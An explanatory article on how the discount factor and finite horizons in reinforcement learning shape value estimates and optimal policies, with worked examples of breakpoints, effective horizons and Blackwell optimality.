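# How Discount Factors and Finite Horizons Shape Value Estimates and Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning

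## Rewards, values and horizons

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. An action can reduce reward now but increase it much later, so the problem is incomplete until someone specifies how much weight later rewards get. Two numbers usually specify this. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay. The horizon, H, is the number of future steps whose rewards count. Both help determine which behaviour is optimal and affect how hard it is to find from limited experience.

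### The decision process

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history adds no information about what happens next. Whether that holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose state is only its current camera image. The robot could be moving at different speeds when it captures two identical images, so the same action can lead to different places.

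Bista's running example is a drone that provides wireless coverage. When its battery is low, it can stay above a crowd of users or leave to recharge. All the definitions here use a simplified version with invented numbers. In the state "low battery", staying earns 5, after which the battery either dies, ending all future rewards, or remains low, each with probability ½. Recharging earns 0 and leads to the state "full battery".

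A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. "Always stay" is a policy. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, each with its discount weight:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If the drone stays for two steps and its battery then dies, the return at γ = 0.9 is 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5. Another run under the same policy may end after one step (return 5) or three (return 13.55). The value of a state under a given policy is the expected return from that state, which is about 9.09 for "always stay". The value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards.

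Nobody has to list the possible runs to get 9.09. The return has a recursive form, since everything after the first reward is itself a return, one step later and so multiplied by γ. Taking expectations gives the Bellman equation, here for a policy that picks action a in state s:

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over next states s′.

For the drone, the equation is V = 5 + 0.9 × ½ × V, so V = 5/0.55 ≈ 9.09. The version for optimal behaviour uses the best action instead of the policy's action. Suppose a full battery has value 20. Recharging at once gives no immediate reward but is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. Staying one more step and then recharging if the battery survives is worth 13.1, so recharging at once is the best action.

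### Four ways of counting the future

The simplest objective is the total reward up to a fixed horizon H, which sums the rewards r₀ through r_{H−1} with equal weights and ignores later rewards. It suits tasks with a known deadline. Under this objective, the best action generally depends on both the state and the number of steps remaining. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) give the example of basketball, where a shot from beyond half court is a good idea only in the final seconds.

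Many tasks have no fixed end time. A game finishes when someone wins, and the length of a conversation with a chatbot, an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), depends on both parties. The objective in such tasks is the total reward until the episode ends, which happens when the process reaches a terminal state. A terminal state is defined as one that leads only to itself and always gives a reward of 0, so the same equations cover tasks that end and tasks that do not.

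Discounted reward is the return G above, summed over an unlimited future with γ below 1. Discounting gives the agent some incentive to reach rewards sooner. Murphy notes that at γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters.

The remaining objective, average reward (or gain), is the long-run reward per step, defined as the limit of the total reward over n steps divided by n as n grows. It needs no discount factor, but rewards collected only at the start do not affect it. A policy that collects a million in its first hundred steps has the same average reward as one that collects nothing in those steps, if the two behave alike afterwards.

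A physical task does not always determine which objective to use. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto formulate the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart in two ways. In the episodic version, the reward is 1 for each step before the pole falls, so the return is the number of steps it stayed up. In the continuing version, the reward is −1 at a fall and 0 otherwise, so a first fall k steps away contributes −γᵏ to the return. In both versions, a later fall is better than an earlier one.

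In other tasks the choice of objective changes which policy is optimal. *Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, contains an example with a single decision among three actions. Its figures are consistent with the actions leading to rewards of 2, 10 and 11 per step, after waits of two, five and six steps respectively.

| Objective | Pays 2 after 2 steps | Pays 10 after 5 steps | Pays 11 after 6 steps |
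|---|---|---|---|
| Total over 5 steps | **6** | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 16.2 | **59.0** | 58.5 |
| Average per step | 2 | 10 | **11** |

The three objectives lead to different actions in the same environment. Each action is correct for its own objective.

### What a discount below 1 secures

Without discounting, the sum of rewards over an infinite horizon can be infinite. It then can't distinguish a policy that earns 1 per step from one that earns 2 per step, since both totals are infinite. If γ is below 1 and no reward exceeds r_max in absolute value, the return is at most r_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r_max/(1−γ). For γ = 0.9, this bound is 10 r_max.

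The second benefit concerns computation. One can solve the Bellman equation by guessing a value for every state, putting the guesses into the right-hand side, and repeating with the results. This procedure, value iteration, converges because each round shrinks the error. Take two sets of guesses that differ by at most d in any state. Averaging over next states cannot widen the gap, and neither can choosing the best action, while multiplication by γ cuts it to at most γd. In symbols, with B for the update and ‖·‖ for the largest difference over all states,

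‖Bv − Bv′‖ ≤ γ‖v − v′‖.

Such an update is a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, the true optimal values, and the iteration approaches it from any starting guess. Guaranteeing a 1,000-fold reduction in the initial error takes 66 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 688 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 the guarantee no longer holds. For example, in a one-state problem with a reward of 1 per step, the update is v ← 1 + v, so the estimate grows without limit.

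### Discounting as a random ending

The discount factor γ can also be interpreted as the probability that an undiscounted task continues after each step, whatever the agent does. If steps are numbered from 0 and T is the last step whose reward counts, then T = t has probability (1−γ)γᵗ, the form given in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The task is still running at step t with probability γᵗ, so the reward at that step adds γᵗrₜ to the expected total. Summing these contributions over all steps gives the discounted return.

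Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the two-player counterpart of the MDP and assumed that play ends with probability 1. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later dropped this assumption.

This reading lets an engineer check γ against a system's expected life. By Murphy's rule of thumb, γ = 1 − 1/T corresponds to a life of about T steps, so γ = 0.95 with 0.1-second steps implies a life of about two seconds. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an industrial process with one-hour steps and a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is about 175,200 hours, and solving γ^175,200 = 0.7 gives γ ≈ 0.999998. A discount factor of 0.99 per step, common in reinforcement learning, would give the same process an expected life of about four days.

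The equivalence requires that the chance of ending not depend on states or actions. Where it does, as Dewanto and Gallagher point out, a constant γ can misrepresent it. For example, the drone's ½ risk of a dead battery arises only if it stays, so that risk belongs in the transition probabilities, not in γ. The equivalence also holds only in expectation. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the discounted return is always exactly 10, whereas the randomly ending task yields 1 on some runs and 40 on others, with a mean of 10. A risk-sensitive agent would therefore distinguish between the two. The equivalence can also fail in models closely related to the MDP. In the randomised shortest-paths setting of *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* (2018), discounting the costs and stopping at random lead to different equations.

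*Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) shows that when an episode's length is random and independent of what the agent does, the weight on the reward at step h is the probability that the episode lasts to step h. With a fixed horizon H, this weight is 1 up to step H and 0 afterwards. Ordinary geometric discounting is the case in which the risk of stopping is the same at every step.

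### The effective horizon

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is called the effective horizon and is a rough guide to how far ahead a discounted agent looks. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 at γ = 0.99, and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. It is also the expected number of rewards the agent collects if the episode ends with probability 1−γ after each step.

Rewards beyond the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), can still carry much of the total weight. The share of the weight that lies beyond the first n steps is γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and about 37 per cent of the weight falls after that (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). It takes 459 steps to get the remainder down to 1 per cent. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) describes the contribution of later steps as becoming negligible on the scale of the effective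 horizon, which is true only if "scale" means several multiples of it. If γ is interpreted as the probability that a run continues after each step, half of all runs are over by step 69, and more than a third outlast step 100.

Dewanto and Gallagher give a bound of γ^τ r_max/(1−γ) on the loss from truncating the discounted sum of rewards after τ steps. With rewards no larger than 1 and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 requires 917 steps, more than nine effective horizons.

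The best action also depends on the size of the rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 3 that arrives after 100 steps has a discounted value of about 1.1, more than a reward of 1 now. The effective horizon describes only the discount weights, so a large enough reward beyond it can still determine the best action.

### Two branches

The effect of γ is easy to compute when an agent makes one irrevocable choice between two branches. The steady branch gives a reward of 1 per step forever, so its value is 1/(1−γ). The delayed branch gives no reward for 10 steps and then 2 per step forever, so its value is 2γ¹⁰/(1−γ).

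| | Steady branch | Delayed branch |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | **10** | 6.97 |
| γ = 0.99 | 100 | **180.9** |

At γ = 0.9, the ten steps without reward carry 65 per cent of the total discount weight, so doubling the reward over the remaining 35 per cent does not make up for the delay. At γ = 0.99, the same ten steps carry under 10 per cent, and the doubled reward more than makes up for the delay. The preferred branch therefore switches at a discount factor between these two values, even though the environment is the same.

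### Why discount at all

Which of the two answers is right depends on why γ is used. Sometimes γ describes part of the task, such as the interest that money earns or the chance that a machine fails or is shut down. A discount factor of γ per period corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ, so γ = 0.95 a year means about 5.3 per cent. If γ = 0.9 because the task has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each step, an agent on the delayed branch has a 35 per cent chance of receiving its first reward, and the steady branch is the correct choice.

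Often the task contains no such preference or risk, and the designer adds γ for mathematical convenience. Dewanto and Gallagher call this artificial discounting, since γ is part of the solution method rather than the problem. Besides giving finite sums and a contraction, discounting avoids an assumption made by the simpler average-reward algorithms, that every policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* finds bounded sums an unsatisfactory explanation of γ. The criticism is fair, because the need for bounded sums is no reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.999.

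A designer may also lower γ to make learning easier. Distant rewards depend on many random events, so estimates that include them are noisy. A smaller γ reduces the noise but introduces a systematic error, because the agent now learns the values of a problem that gives distant rewards less weight. The designer therefore needs two discounts, an evaluation discount for judging the finished policy and a training discount, possibly lower, for the learning algorithm. Training with a lower discount can produce a worse policy. An agent that trains at 0.9 takes the steady branch even if it learns its values perfectly. If the evaluation discount is 0.99, it gets 100 instead of the 180.9 available.

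## How the best policy changes with the discount factor

In the two-branch example, the steady branch is better at γ = 0.9 and the delayed branch is better at γ = 0.99. The steady branch has value 1/(1−γ) and the delayed branch has value 2γ¹⁰/(1−γ), so the delayed branch is better exactly when 2γ¹⁰ > 1, which means γ > (½)^(1/10) ≈ 0.933. A value of γ at which the set of optimal policies changes is called a breakpoint, and this problem has only one.

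### Delay and reward ratio

Suppose the delayed branch gives a reward of R per step after a wait of n steps, while the steady branch still gives 1 per step. The branches have equal value when Rγⁿ = 1, so the breakpoint is γ = R^(−1/n). The same formula applies to a choice between a single reward of R after n steps and a single reward of 1 now.

| Reward ratio R | Wait of 10 steps | Wait of 100 steps | Wait of 1,000 steps |
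|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.9905 | 0.99905 | 0.999905 |
| 2 | 0.933 | 0.9931 | 0.99931 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.977 | 0.9977 |

For long waits, the effective horizon at the breakpoint is close to n/ln R. An agent therefore waits for a doubled reward only if its effective horizon is at least about 1.4 times the wait. This threshold is about 0.43 times the wait for a tenfold reward and about 10.5 times the wait for a 10 per cent improvement.

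With more than two options, there can be more breakpoints. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's example, with waits of two, five and six steps, has two. The action with reward 2 is best below γ ≈ 0.585, where 2γ² = 10γ⁵. The action with reward 10 is best from there to γ = 10/11 ≈ 0.909, and the action with reward 11 is best above that. The values 59.0 and 58.5 at γ = 0.9 were close because 0.9 is just below the second breakpoint.

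### Values move continuously, choices jump

Changing γ almost always changes the values, but it changes the best policy only at breakpoints. In the two-branch example, raising γ from 0.90 to 0.93 lifts the value of the steady branch from 10 to 14.3. The steady branch remains the best choice throughout this range, with the delayed branch worth 13.8 at γ = 0.93. At γ = 0.94, the delayed branch is the better choice, worth 18.0 compared with 16.7 for the steady branch.

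*Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg and He, 2026) gives the general result for problems with finitely many states and actions. Finitely many breakpoints divide the range of discount factors from 0 to 1 into open intervals, and the set of optimal policies is constant on each interval. The optimal value is continuous at each breakpoint, so a policy that is optimal just below a breakpoint is also optimal at it, where it ties with the policies that are optimal just above.

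Choosing the policy from the wrong side of a nearby breakpoint therefore loses little value if training and evaluation use the same γ. If the evaluation γ is higher, the loss can be large. With an evaluation γ of 0.99, training at 0.93 instead of 0.94 causes the same loss as training at 0.9.

Feinberg and He also bound how far the optimal values can move between two discount factors α and β:

‖V_β − V_α‖ ≤ |β − α| / (1 − max(α, β)) × min(‖V_α‖, ‖V_β‖),

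where ‖V‖ is the largest absolute value over all states. The same bound holds for the values of any fixed policy. Its denominator makes values much more sensitive near 1. Going from 0.90 to 0.91 can change them by at most 11 per cent of the largest value at 0.90, whereas going from 0.99 to 0.999 can add nine times the largest value at 0.99. The two-branch example attains both limits, since its most valuable state pays 2 per step forever and is worth 2/(1−γ).

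The optimal value can change greatly with γ while the optimal policy stays the same. Suppose the best immediate reward is 3 in every state. Taking it every time is optimal at every γ, because no plan can earn more than 3 per step, but the value rises from 30 at γ = 0.9 to 300 at γ = 0.99. Conversely, Feinberg and He prove that if the optimal value is the same in all states at even one discount factor, the problem has no breakpoints. A breakpoint therefore requires some states to be worth more than others, so that it matters which state an action leads to.

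### Why the number of breakpoints is finite

The proof starts from the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. Write P for the matrix of the policy's transition probabilities, r for the list of its expected rewards in each state, and I for the identity matrix. The Bellman equations for all states together are then (I − γP)V = r, a system of linear equations. Cramer's rule solves such a system with determinants:

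V(s) = det(Aₛ) / det(A), with A = I − γP,

where Aₛ is A with the column for state s replaced by r. Every entry of A is a constant or a linear function of γ, so both determinants are polynomials in γ. The value of a fixed policy in a fixed state is thus a ratio of two polynomials, and so is the difference between two policies' values. That difference is zero only where its numerator is zero. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has finitely many roots, so two policies' values in a state either coincide at every γ or cross finitely often.

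For the drone from the previous section, assume that a full battery is worth 20 regardless of γ. "Always stay" has value 5/(1 − γ/2) and recharging has value 20γ. These values are equal when 2γ² − 4γ + 1 = 0, which has roots at about 0.293 and 1.707. Only 0.293 is a possible discount factor, so the drone should stay when γ is below 0.293 and recharge when γ is above it.

For every γ, some optimal policy is deterministic and always takes the same action in a given state. A finite problem has finitely many such policies, so there are finitely many pairs to compare and finitely many crossings. The set of optimal policies can change only at these crossings.

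The number of breakpoints is finite but not necessarily small. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, show that the polynomial for a pair of policies has degree 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states, and that one of its roots is always γ = 1. With 10 states and two actions in each, there are 1,024 policies and 523,776 pairs, and the values of each pair can cross up to 18 times per state, which gives a very loose upper bound of about 94 million breakpoints. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, show that comparing policies that differ in a single state is enough to bound the last breakpoint, which leaves 5,120 pairs in this example.

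The argument fails when there are infinitely many policies or models to compare. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, describe one such case, in which an agent maximises a risk-adjusted return instead of the expected return. Discounting shrinks later rewards and their risk, so the agent becomes less risk-averse over time. Its best action in a given state can then depend on how many steps have passed. There are infinitely many policies that vary with time, so the number of pairs is no longer finite.

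In a robust MDP, the agent knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and judges each policy by the worst of them. Grand-Clément and Petrik extend the argument for finite MDPs to sets with finitely many corners, such as polyhedra. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) constructs a problem without that restriction in which the worst-case values of two actions cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1, so neither action stays better.

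### More patience can restore the impatient choice

In the examples so far, raising γ moved the choice towards later rewards and never back. That isn't a general rule. Grand-Clément and Petrik give a counterexample with a single decision among three actions. Action 1 pays 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. Action 2 pays 0, then 6, then −8. Action 3 pays 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. Their values are

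- action 1: 1
- action 2: 6γ − 8γ²
- action 3: (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ²

| γ | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **1** | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | **1** | **1** | 0.56 |
| 0.375 | 1 | **1.125** | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | **1** | **1** | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | **1** | 0 | **1** |
| 0.9 | **1** | −1.08 | 0.96 |

Action 1 is optimal when γ is below ¼, action 2 between ¼ and ½, and action 1 again above ½. At low γ, the reward of 6 is discounted too heavily for action 2 to beat an immediate reward of 1. At intermediate γ, action 2 is better because the 6 is discounted less, while the loss of 8 is still reduced more heavily because it comes one step later. At higher γ, the loss offsets too much of the reward, and without discounting action 2 would total −2.

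Action 3's value peaks at 1 when γ = ¾, where it ties with action 1, and is lower than action 1's at every other γ. So ¾ is also a breakpoint, although action 1 is optimal on both sides of it. Because of this tie, the example's Blackwell discount factor, above which every discounted-optimal policy stays optimal as γ approaches 1, is ¾ rather than ½.

Descartes' rule of signs explains when such reversals are possible. If we subtract one option's expected rewards from the other's at each step, the number of discount factors at which the two options tie is at most the number of times the resulting list changes sign. For the delayed branch minus the steady branch, the list is −1 ten times and then +1 forever. It changes sign once, so the choice can switch only once. For action 2 minus action 1, the list is −1, 6, −8, which has two sign changes and gives two ties. A reversal therefore needs at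 least three phases, such as a loss, then a gain, then another loss.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) uses two small environments that differ in just this respect. In the hazard fork, the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately, and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch has a value of 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.276 and 0.724. Agents with γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 therefore both go left, the first because it discounts the 50 so heavily and the second because it gives almost full weight to the loss that follows.

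In Samiei and colleagues' trap-jackpot fork, the left branch again pays 10, and the values they report for the right branch fit a single reward of 200 after four steps. There is one change of sign, so there is one breakpoint, at 20^(−1/4) ≈ 0.473 by the ratio formula. Samiei and colleagues place the switch at 0.5, but at γ = 0.5 their table already lists 12.5 for the right branch and 10 for the left. Because they calculated values in steps of 0.1, their results can only locate the switch between 0.4 and 0.5.

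### Two policies can alternate on any chosen intervals

With enough states, the best policy can switch back and forth arbitrarily many times as the discount factor increases. Theorem 3.7 of Grand-Clément and Petrik shows that for any odd number N and any discount factors 0 < γ₁ < … < γ_{N−1} < 1, there is a problem with N + 1 states in which two policies alternate as the unique optimal policy on the successive intervals between those discount factors.

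The proof constructs an example with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Action 2 leads through a chain of states with rewards r₀, r₁, …, r_{N−1}, so its value is the polynomial r₀ + r₁γ + … + r_{N−1}γ^{N−1}. The rewards can be chosen freely, and exactly one polynomial of degree at most N − 1 passes through N given points, which Lagrange interpolation can find. Grand-Clément and Petrik require the polynomial to equal 1 at each of the N − 1 chosen discount factors and 0.9 at γ = 0. The difference between the two actions' values then has N − 1 distinct roots, the most its degree allows, so it changes sign at each one.

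For breakpoints at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the value of action 2 works out as

1 − 0.1(1 − γ/0.2)(1 − γ/0.4)(1 − γ/0.6)(1 − γ/0.8).

Multiplying this out gives rewards of about 0.9, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60. Action 2 is best when the discount factor is between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8, and action 1 is best elsewhere. Since N is odd, the number of breakpoints is even, so action 1 is best on the last interval as well as the first.

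The theorem establishes what is possible but doesn't describe typical tasks. At γ = 0.3, action 2 is worth 1.004 against 1 for action 1, an advantage of less than a thousandth of the largest reward in the chain. Increasing the 0.1 in the formula would enlarge both the advantage and the later rewards in nearly the same proportion. An agent learning from noisy experience would have difficulty detecting these reversals, and would lose little by missing them. The hazard fork is a more realistic warning because it needs only three rewards, and at γ = 0.5 the right branch is better by 2.5, or 25 per cent.

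### Computing the breakpoints

If the transition probabilities and rewards are known, an algorithm can find every interval exactly. Smallwood did this in 1966, and Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg returned to the problem in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems* (1985). According to Grand-Clément and Petrik, this approach treats the problem as a linear program whose entries are power series instead of numbers. The simplex method, which solves linear programs by moving from one candidate solution to a better one, then works through the whole range of γ.

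The three-action example shows how the search works. At γ = 0 only immediate rewards count, so action 1 is optimal. As γ increases, the first action to match it is action 2, at γ = ¼, the smallest solution of 6γ − 8γ² = 1. Action 2 is then optimal until ½, where action 1 matches it again. Action 3 would not match action 2 until about 0.536, so the next switch is back to action 1. Above ½, action 2 never matches action 1 again, and action 3 equals action 1 at ¾ without exceeding it. Action 1 can therefore stay in place through the tie, and the search reaches γ = 1 with three intervals.

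In a larger problem, each step compares ratios of polynomials for every state and action. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that the method finishes after finitely many operations, but with no guarantee on how many. In 2023, they knew of no available implementation.

### What a sweep of γ finds and misses

Most practitioners take the simpler approach of training or solving at several values of γ and comparing the results. When the model is known, this gives the optimal policy at each value tried. If two neighbouring values give different policies, at least one breakpoint lies between them, and repeatedly halving the interval can locate one.

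Results are harder to interpret when an agent learns from experience. Samiei and colleagues trained agents in MiniGrid, a set of small grid-world tasks, at ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1, spaced so that the effective horizon roughly doubled each time. In a foraging task with 40 rewards in two clusters, γ = 0.938 (an effective horizon of 16 steps) worked best when the clusters were tight, and γ = 0.969 (32 steps) worked best when they were spread out. Larger discount factors also did better when there were fewer rewards. In another task, with a large reward that disappeared after a time limit and eight small ones scattered over four rooms, the best effective horizon was 128 steps.

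These results show that a good training discount depends on the task, but they don't locate breakpoints. Samiei and colleagues judged the agents mainly by total undiscounted reward. A policy that is optimal at γ = 1 has the highest total by definition, yet training with γ = 1 was not best in any of these tasks, so the difference must come from what the agents learned. One likely cause is that the agents' state included only their position and orientation, not which rewards they had already collected. A plot of performance against γ therefore reflects changes both in which policy is optimal and in how well the agent learns it.

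Even with exact solutions, a sweep over γ can miss a policy that is best only between two of the sampled values. In the hazard fork, a sweep over 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 returns "left" every time, so γ appears not to matter. Finding the same best policy at two values of γ doesn't show that it is best between them unless something rules out a switch away and back, such as a single change of sign in the reward differences.

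Feinberg and He's bound can sometimes rule out a change of optimal policy at nearby discount factors. At γ = 0.99, the delayed branch leads by 80.9 and the largest value in any state is 200. The two policies' values must change by a combined 80.9 to erase that lead, which the bound rules out for every γ from about 0.988 to 0.9916. This range is valid but very conservative, since the actual breakpoint is at 0.933. The bound is also a reason to space a sweep by effective horizon rather than in equal steps of γ. Each time the effective horizon doubles, the bound limits the change in values to the largest value before the step. For a step of 0.009 in γ, it allows a change of about 2 per cent of that largest value near γ = 0.5, but 900 per cent between 0.99 and 0.999.

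A sweep over discount factors can misplace a breakpoint if the planning horizon is short. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Lewis and Paul, 2019) shows that the number of steps a planner must look ahead to find the right first action grows without limit near certain discount factors.

The last breakpoint may also lie above the highest γ in the sweep, so without further knowledge of the task, an unchanged policy over the top few values does not rule out a change at a higher one. For example, the delayed branch might start to give a reward of 2 per step only after a fair coin, tossed once per step, has come up heads 20 times in a row. The agent needs about 20 states to track the current run of heads, but the average wait is about 2.1 million steps. The delayed branch then overtakes the steady one only at γ ≈ 0.9999995, and in a sweep that stops at 0.999, the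 steady branch is best at every value. Allamigeon and colleagues cite constructions with random transitions in which the effective horizon at the last breakpoint grows on the order of 2^(n/3) with the number of states n.

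## What happens as the discount factor approaches one

Above the last breakpoint, raising γ no longer changes the set of optimal policies. These policies have the highest long-run average reward per step, and discounting also breaks ties between policies with the same average reward. Depending on the problem, this final interval can start at a moderate discount factor or at one extremely close to 1.

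### Gain and bias

For a fixed policy in a finite problem, the discounted value near γ = 1 splits into three parts:

V(s) = g(s)/(1−γ) + h(s) + e(s, γ).

The first part is the policy's gain g (its average reward per step) multiplied by the effective horizon. The second part is the bias h, the expected total, over all future steps, of the reward minus the gain. It reflects the rewards the policy collects before it reaches its long-run behaviour. If the rewards cycle forever, this running total oscillates, and the bias is its average. The last part, e, goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Dewanto and Gallagher trace the expansion to a 1962 paper by David Blackwell, after whom Blackwell optimality is named.

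A machine has two states, idle and running. Once running, it stays running and earns 1 per step. In the idle state, the quick policy earns 3 and gets the machine running by the next step. The slow policy earns 0 on each idle step and has a ½ chance of getting the machine running by the next one. Both policies have a gain of 1. The quick policy earns 2 more than the gain on its single idle step, so its bias in the idle state is 2. The slow policy spends two steps idle on average and earns 1 less than the gain on each, so its bias there is −2.

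| Value in the idle state | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick policy | 12 | 102 | 1,002 |
| Slow policy | 8.18 | 98.02 | 998.002 |
| Difference | 3.82 | 3.98 | 3.998 |

The gain and bias alone would give the slow policy values of 8, 98 and 998 at γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, so e falls from 0.18 at γ = 0.9 to 0.002 at γ = 0.999. As γ approaches one, both policies' values grow without limit, but the difference between them approaches 4, which is the difference between their biases.

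### Average reward ignores any finite loss

A policy is average-reward optimal if no other policy has a higher gain from any state. Both machine policies meet this definition, and so would a policy that lost a million units of reward while starting the machine.

Under the criterion, any increase in gain also justifies a one-off loss of any size. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and can take a single loss of 1,000,000 to earn 1.001 per step from then on. Average-reward optimality requires taking the loss, but a discounted agent takes it only if the effective horizon is longer than about a billion steps.

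### From average-reward to Blackwell optimality

Bias optimality breaks ties between average-reward optimal policies by choosing the one with the highest bias, so it selects the quick policy. It can still leave ties. Dewanto and Gallagher give a three-state example in which two policies each collect a total of 2 and then nothing. This description fits, for example, a first policy that receives 2 immediately and a second that receives 1 immediately and 1 on the next step. Both have gain 0 and bias 2, but their discounted values are 2 and 1 + γ, so the first is better at every γ below 1.

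In 1969, Arthur Veinott defined a series of criteria that detect such differences. A policy π* is n-discount optimal, for n = −1, 0, 1, …, if for every policy π and every state s

lim (1−γ)^(−n) [V_π*(s) − V_π(s)] ≥ 0 as γ → 1.

A larger n magnifies smaller differences in value. In the three-state example, the policies' values differ by 1 − γ. At n = 0, this difference goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, so the policies tie. At n = 1, the formula divides the difference by 1 − γ, which gives 1, so only the policy that collects the reward of 2 immediately meets the criterion.

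| Criterion | n | How it ranks policies |
|---|---|---|
| Average-reward optimal | −1 | By gain |
| Bias optimal | 0 | By gain, then bias |
| n-discount optimal | 1 or more | By gain, bias and the next n terms of the expansion |
| Blackwell optimal | every n | By all terms |

Each criterion implies the ones above it in the table. A Blackwell-optimal policy, which is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, satisfies all of them. For a problem with |S| states, checking the criteria up to n = |S| − 2 is enough to establish Blackwell optimality.

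Bias can matter even in recurrent problems, where every policy keeps returning to every state. Dewanto and Gallagher state that these refinements are unnecessary in such problems, arguing that only the gain matters because the agent never leaves any state behind for good. This is true if only one policy has the highest gain, but it can fail when policies tie. Suppose a shop is either stocked or empty. An empty shop earns nothing and has a ½ chance per step of being stocked again. A stocked shop can sell everything for 3 and become empty, or sell for 2 with a ½ chance of remaining stocked. Selling everything earns 3 in a third of all steps, and the cautious policy earns 2 in half of them, so both have a gain of 1. But for a stocked shop at γ = 0.99, selling everything is worth 101.34 and the cautious policy 101. The difference tends to ⅓ as γ approaches 1, and selling everything is better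 at every γ below 1.

### The Blackwell discount factor

The Blackwell discount factor, γ_Bw, is the smallest number such that, at every γ above it, the discounted-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. Solving the discounted problem at any such γ therefore gives a Blackwell-optimal policy, which is also average-reward optimal.

A particular Blackwell-optimal policy can become optimal, and stay optimal, from a discount factor below γ_Bw. In the three-action example of the previous section, action 1 is optimal from γ = ½ onward, while γ_Bw is ¾. An algorithm that solves the problem at γ = ¾, where actions 1 and 3 tie, may return action 3, whose undiscounted total is 8/9, compared with 1 for action 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that earlier papers often overlooked the difference between these two thresholds, and that Dewanto and Gallagher use the symbol γ_Bw for the lower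 one.

With exact arithmetic, the distinction matters only at the isolated values of γ where such ties occur. An approximate algorithm can also go wrong near those values. At γ = 0.74, action 3 is worth 0.9998, so an algorithm with an error of 0.001 can't reliably distinguish it from action 1.

γ_Bw exists in every finite problem because, as the previous section showed, the value curves of all policies cross only finitely often. The highest crossing, γ̄, is therefore below 1. Above γ̄, the difference between two policies' values never changes sign, so a policy that is optimal at one γ above γ̄ is optimal at all of them. That policy is Blackwell optimal, which means γ_Bw ≤ γ̄.

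### The 2023 bound

The proof gives no bound on how close to 1 γ_Bw can be. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, Andersson and Miltersen were the first to bound it, in *The Complexity of Solving Stochastic Games on Graphs* (2009). Their result covers two-player games that include MDPs as a special case, but they did not try to make the bound tight. In 2023, Grand-Clément and Petrik gave an explicit bound for MDPs that needs no assumption about which states a policy can reach. It does require rational probabilities and rewards, with every probability a multiple of 1/m and every reward a multiple of 1/m between −r/m and r/m.

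The bound uses the polynomials from the previous section, which have roots at the crossings and at γ = 1. Multiplying such a polynomial by m^(2|S|) makes all its coefficients integers. A theorem published by Siegfried Rump in 1979 gives a minimum distance between distinct roots of an integer polynomial, so the last crossing must be at least that far below 1. The result is γ_Bw < 1 − η, where

η = 1 / [2 N^(N/2+2) (L+1)^N], N = 2|S| − 1, L = 2|S| · r · m^(2|S|) · 4^|S|.

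In a problem with two states, where probabilities and rewards are multiples of 0.1 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, m = 10 and r = 10. Then N = 3 and L = 6,400,000, which gives η ≈ 4 × 10⁻²³. Being sure of a Blackwell-optimal policy would require a γ within 4 × 10⁻²³ of 1, an effective horizon of about 2.4 × 10²² steps. Standard double-precision arithmetic rounds such a γ to exactly 1.

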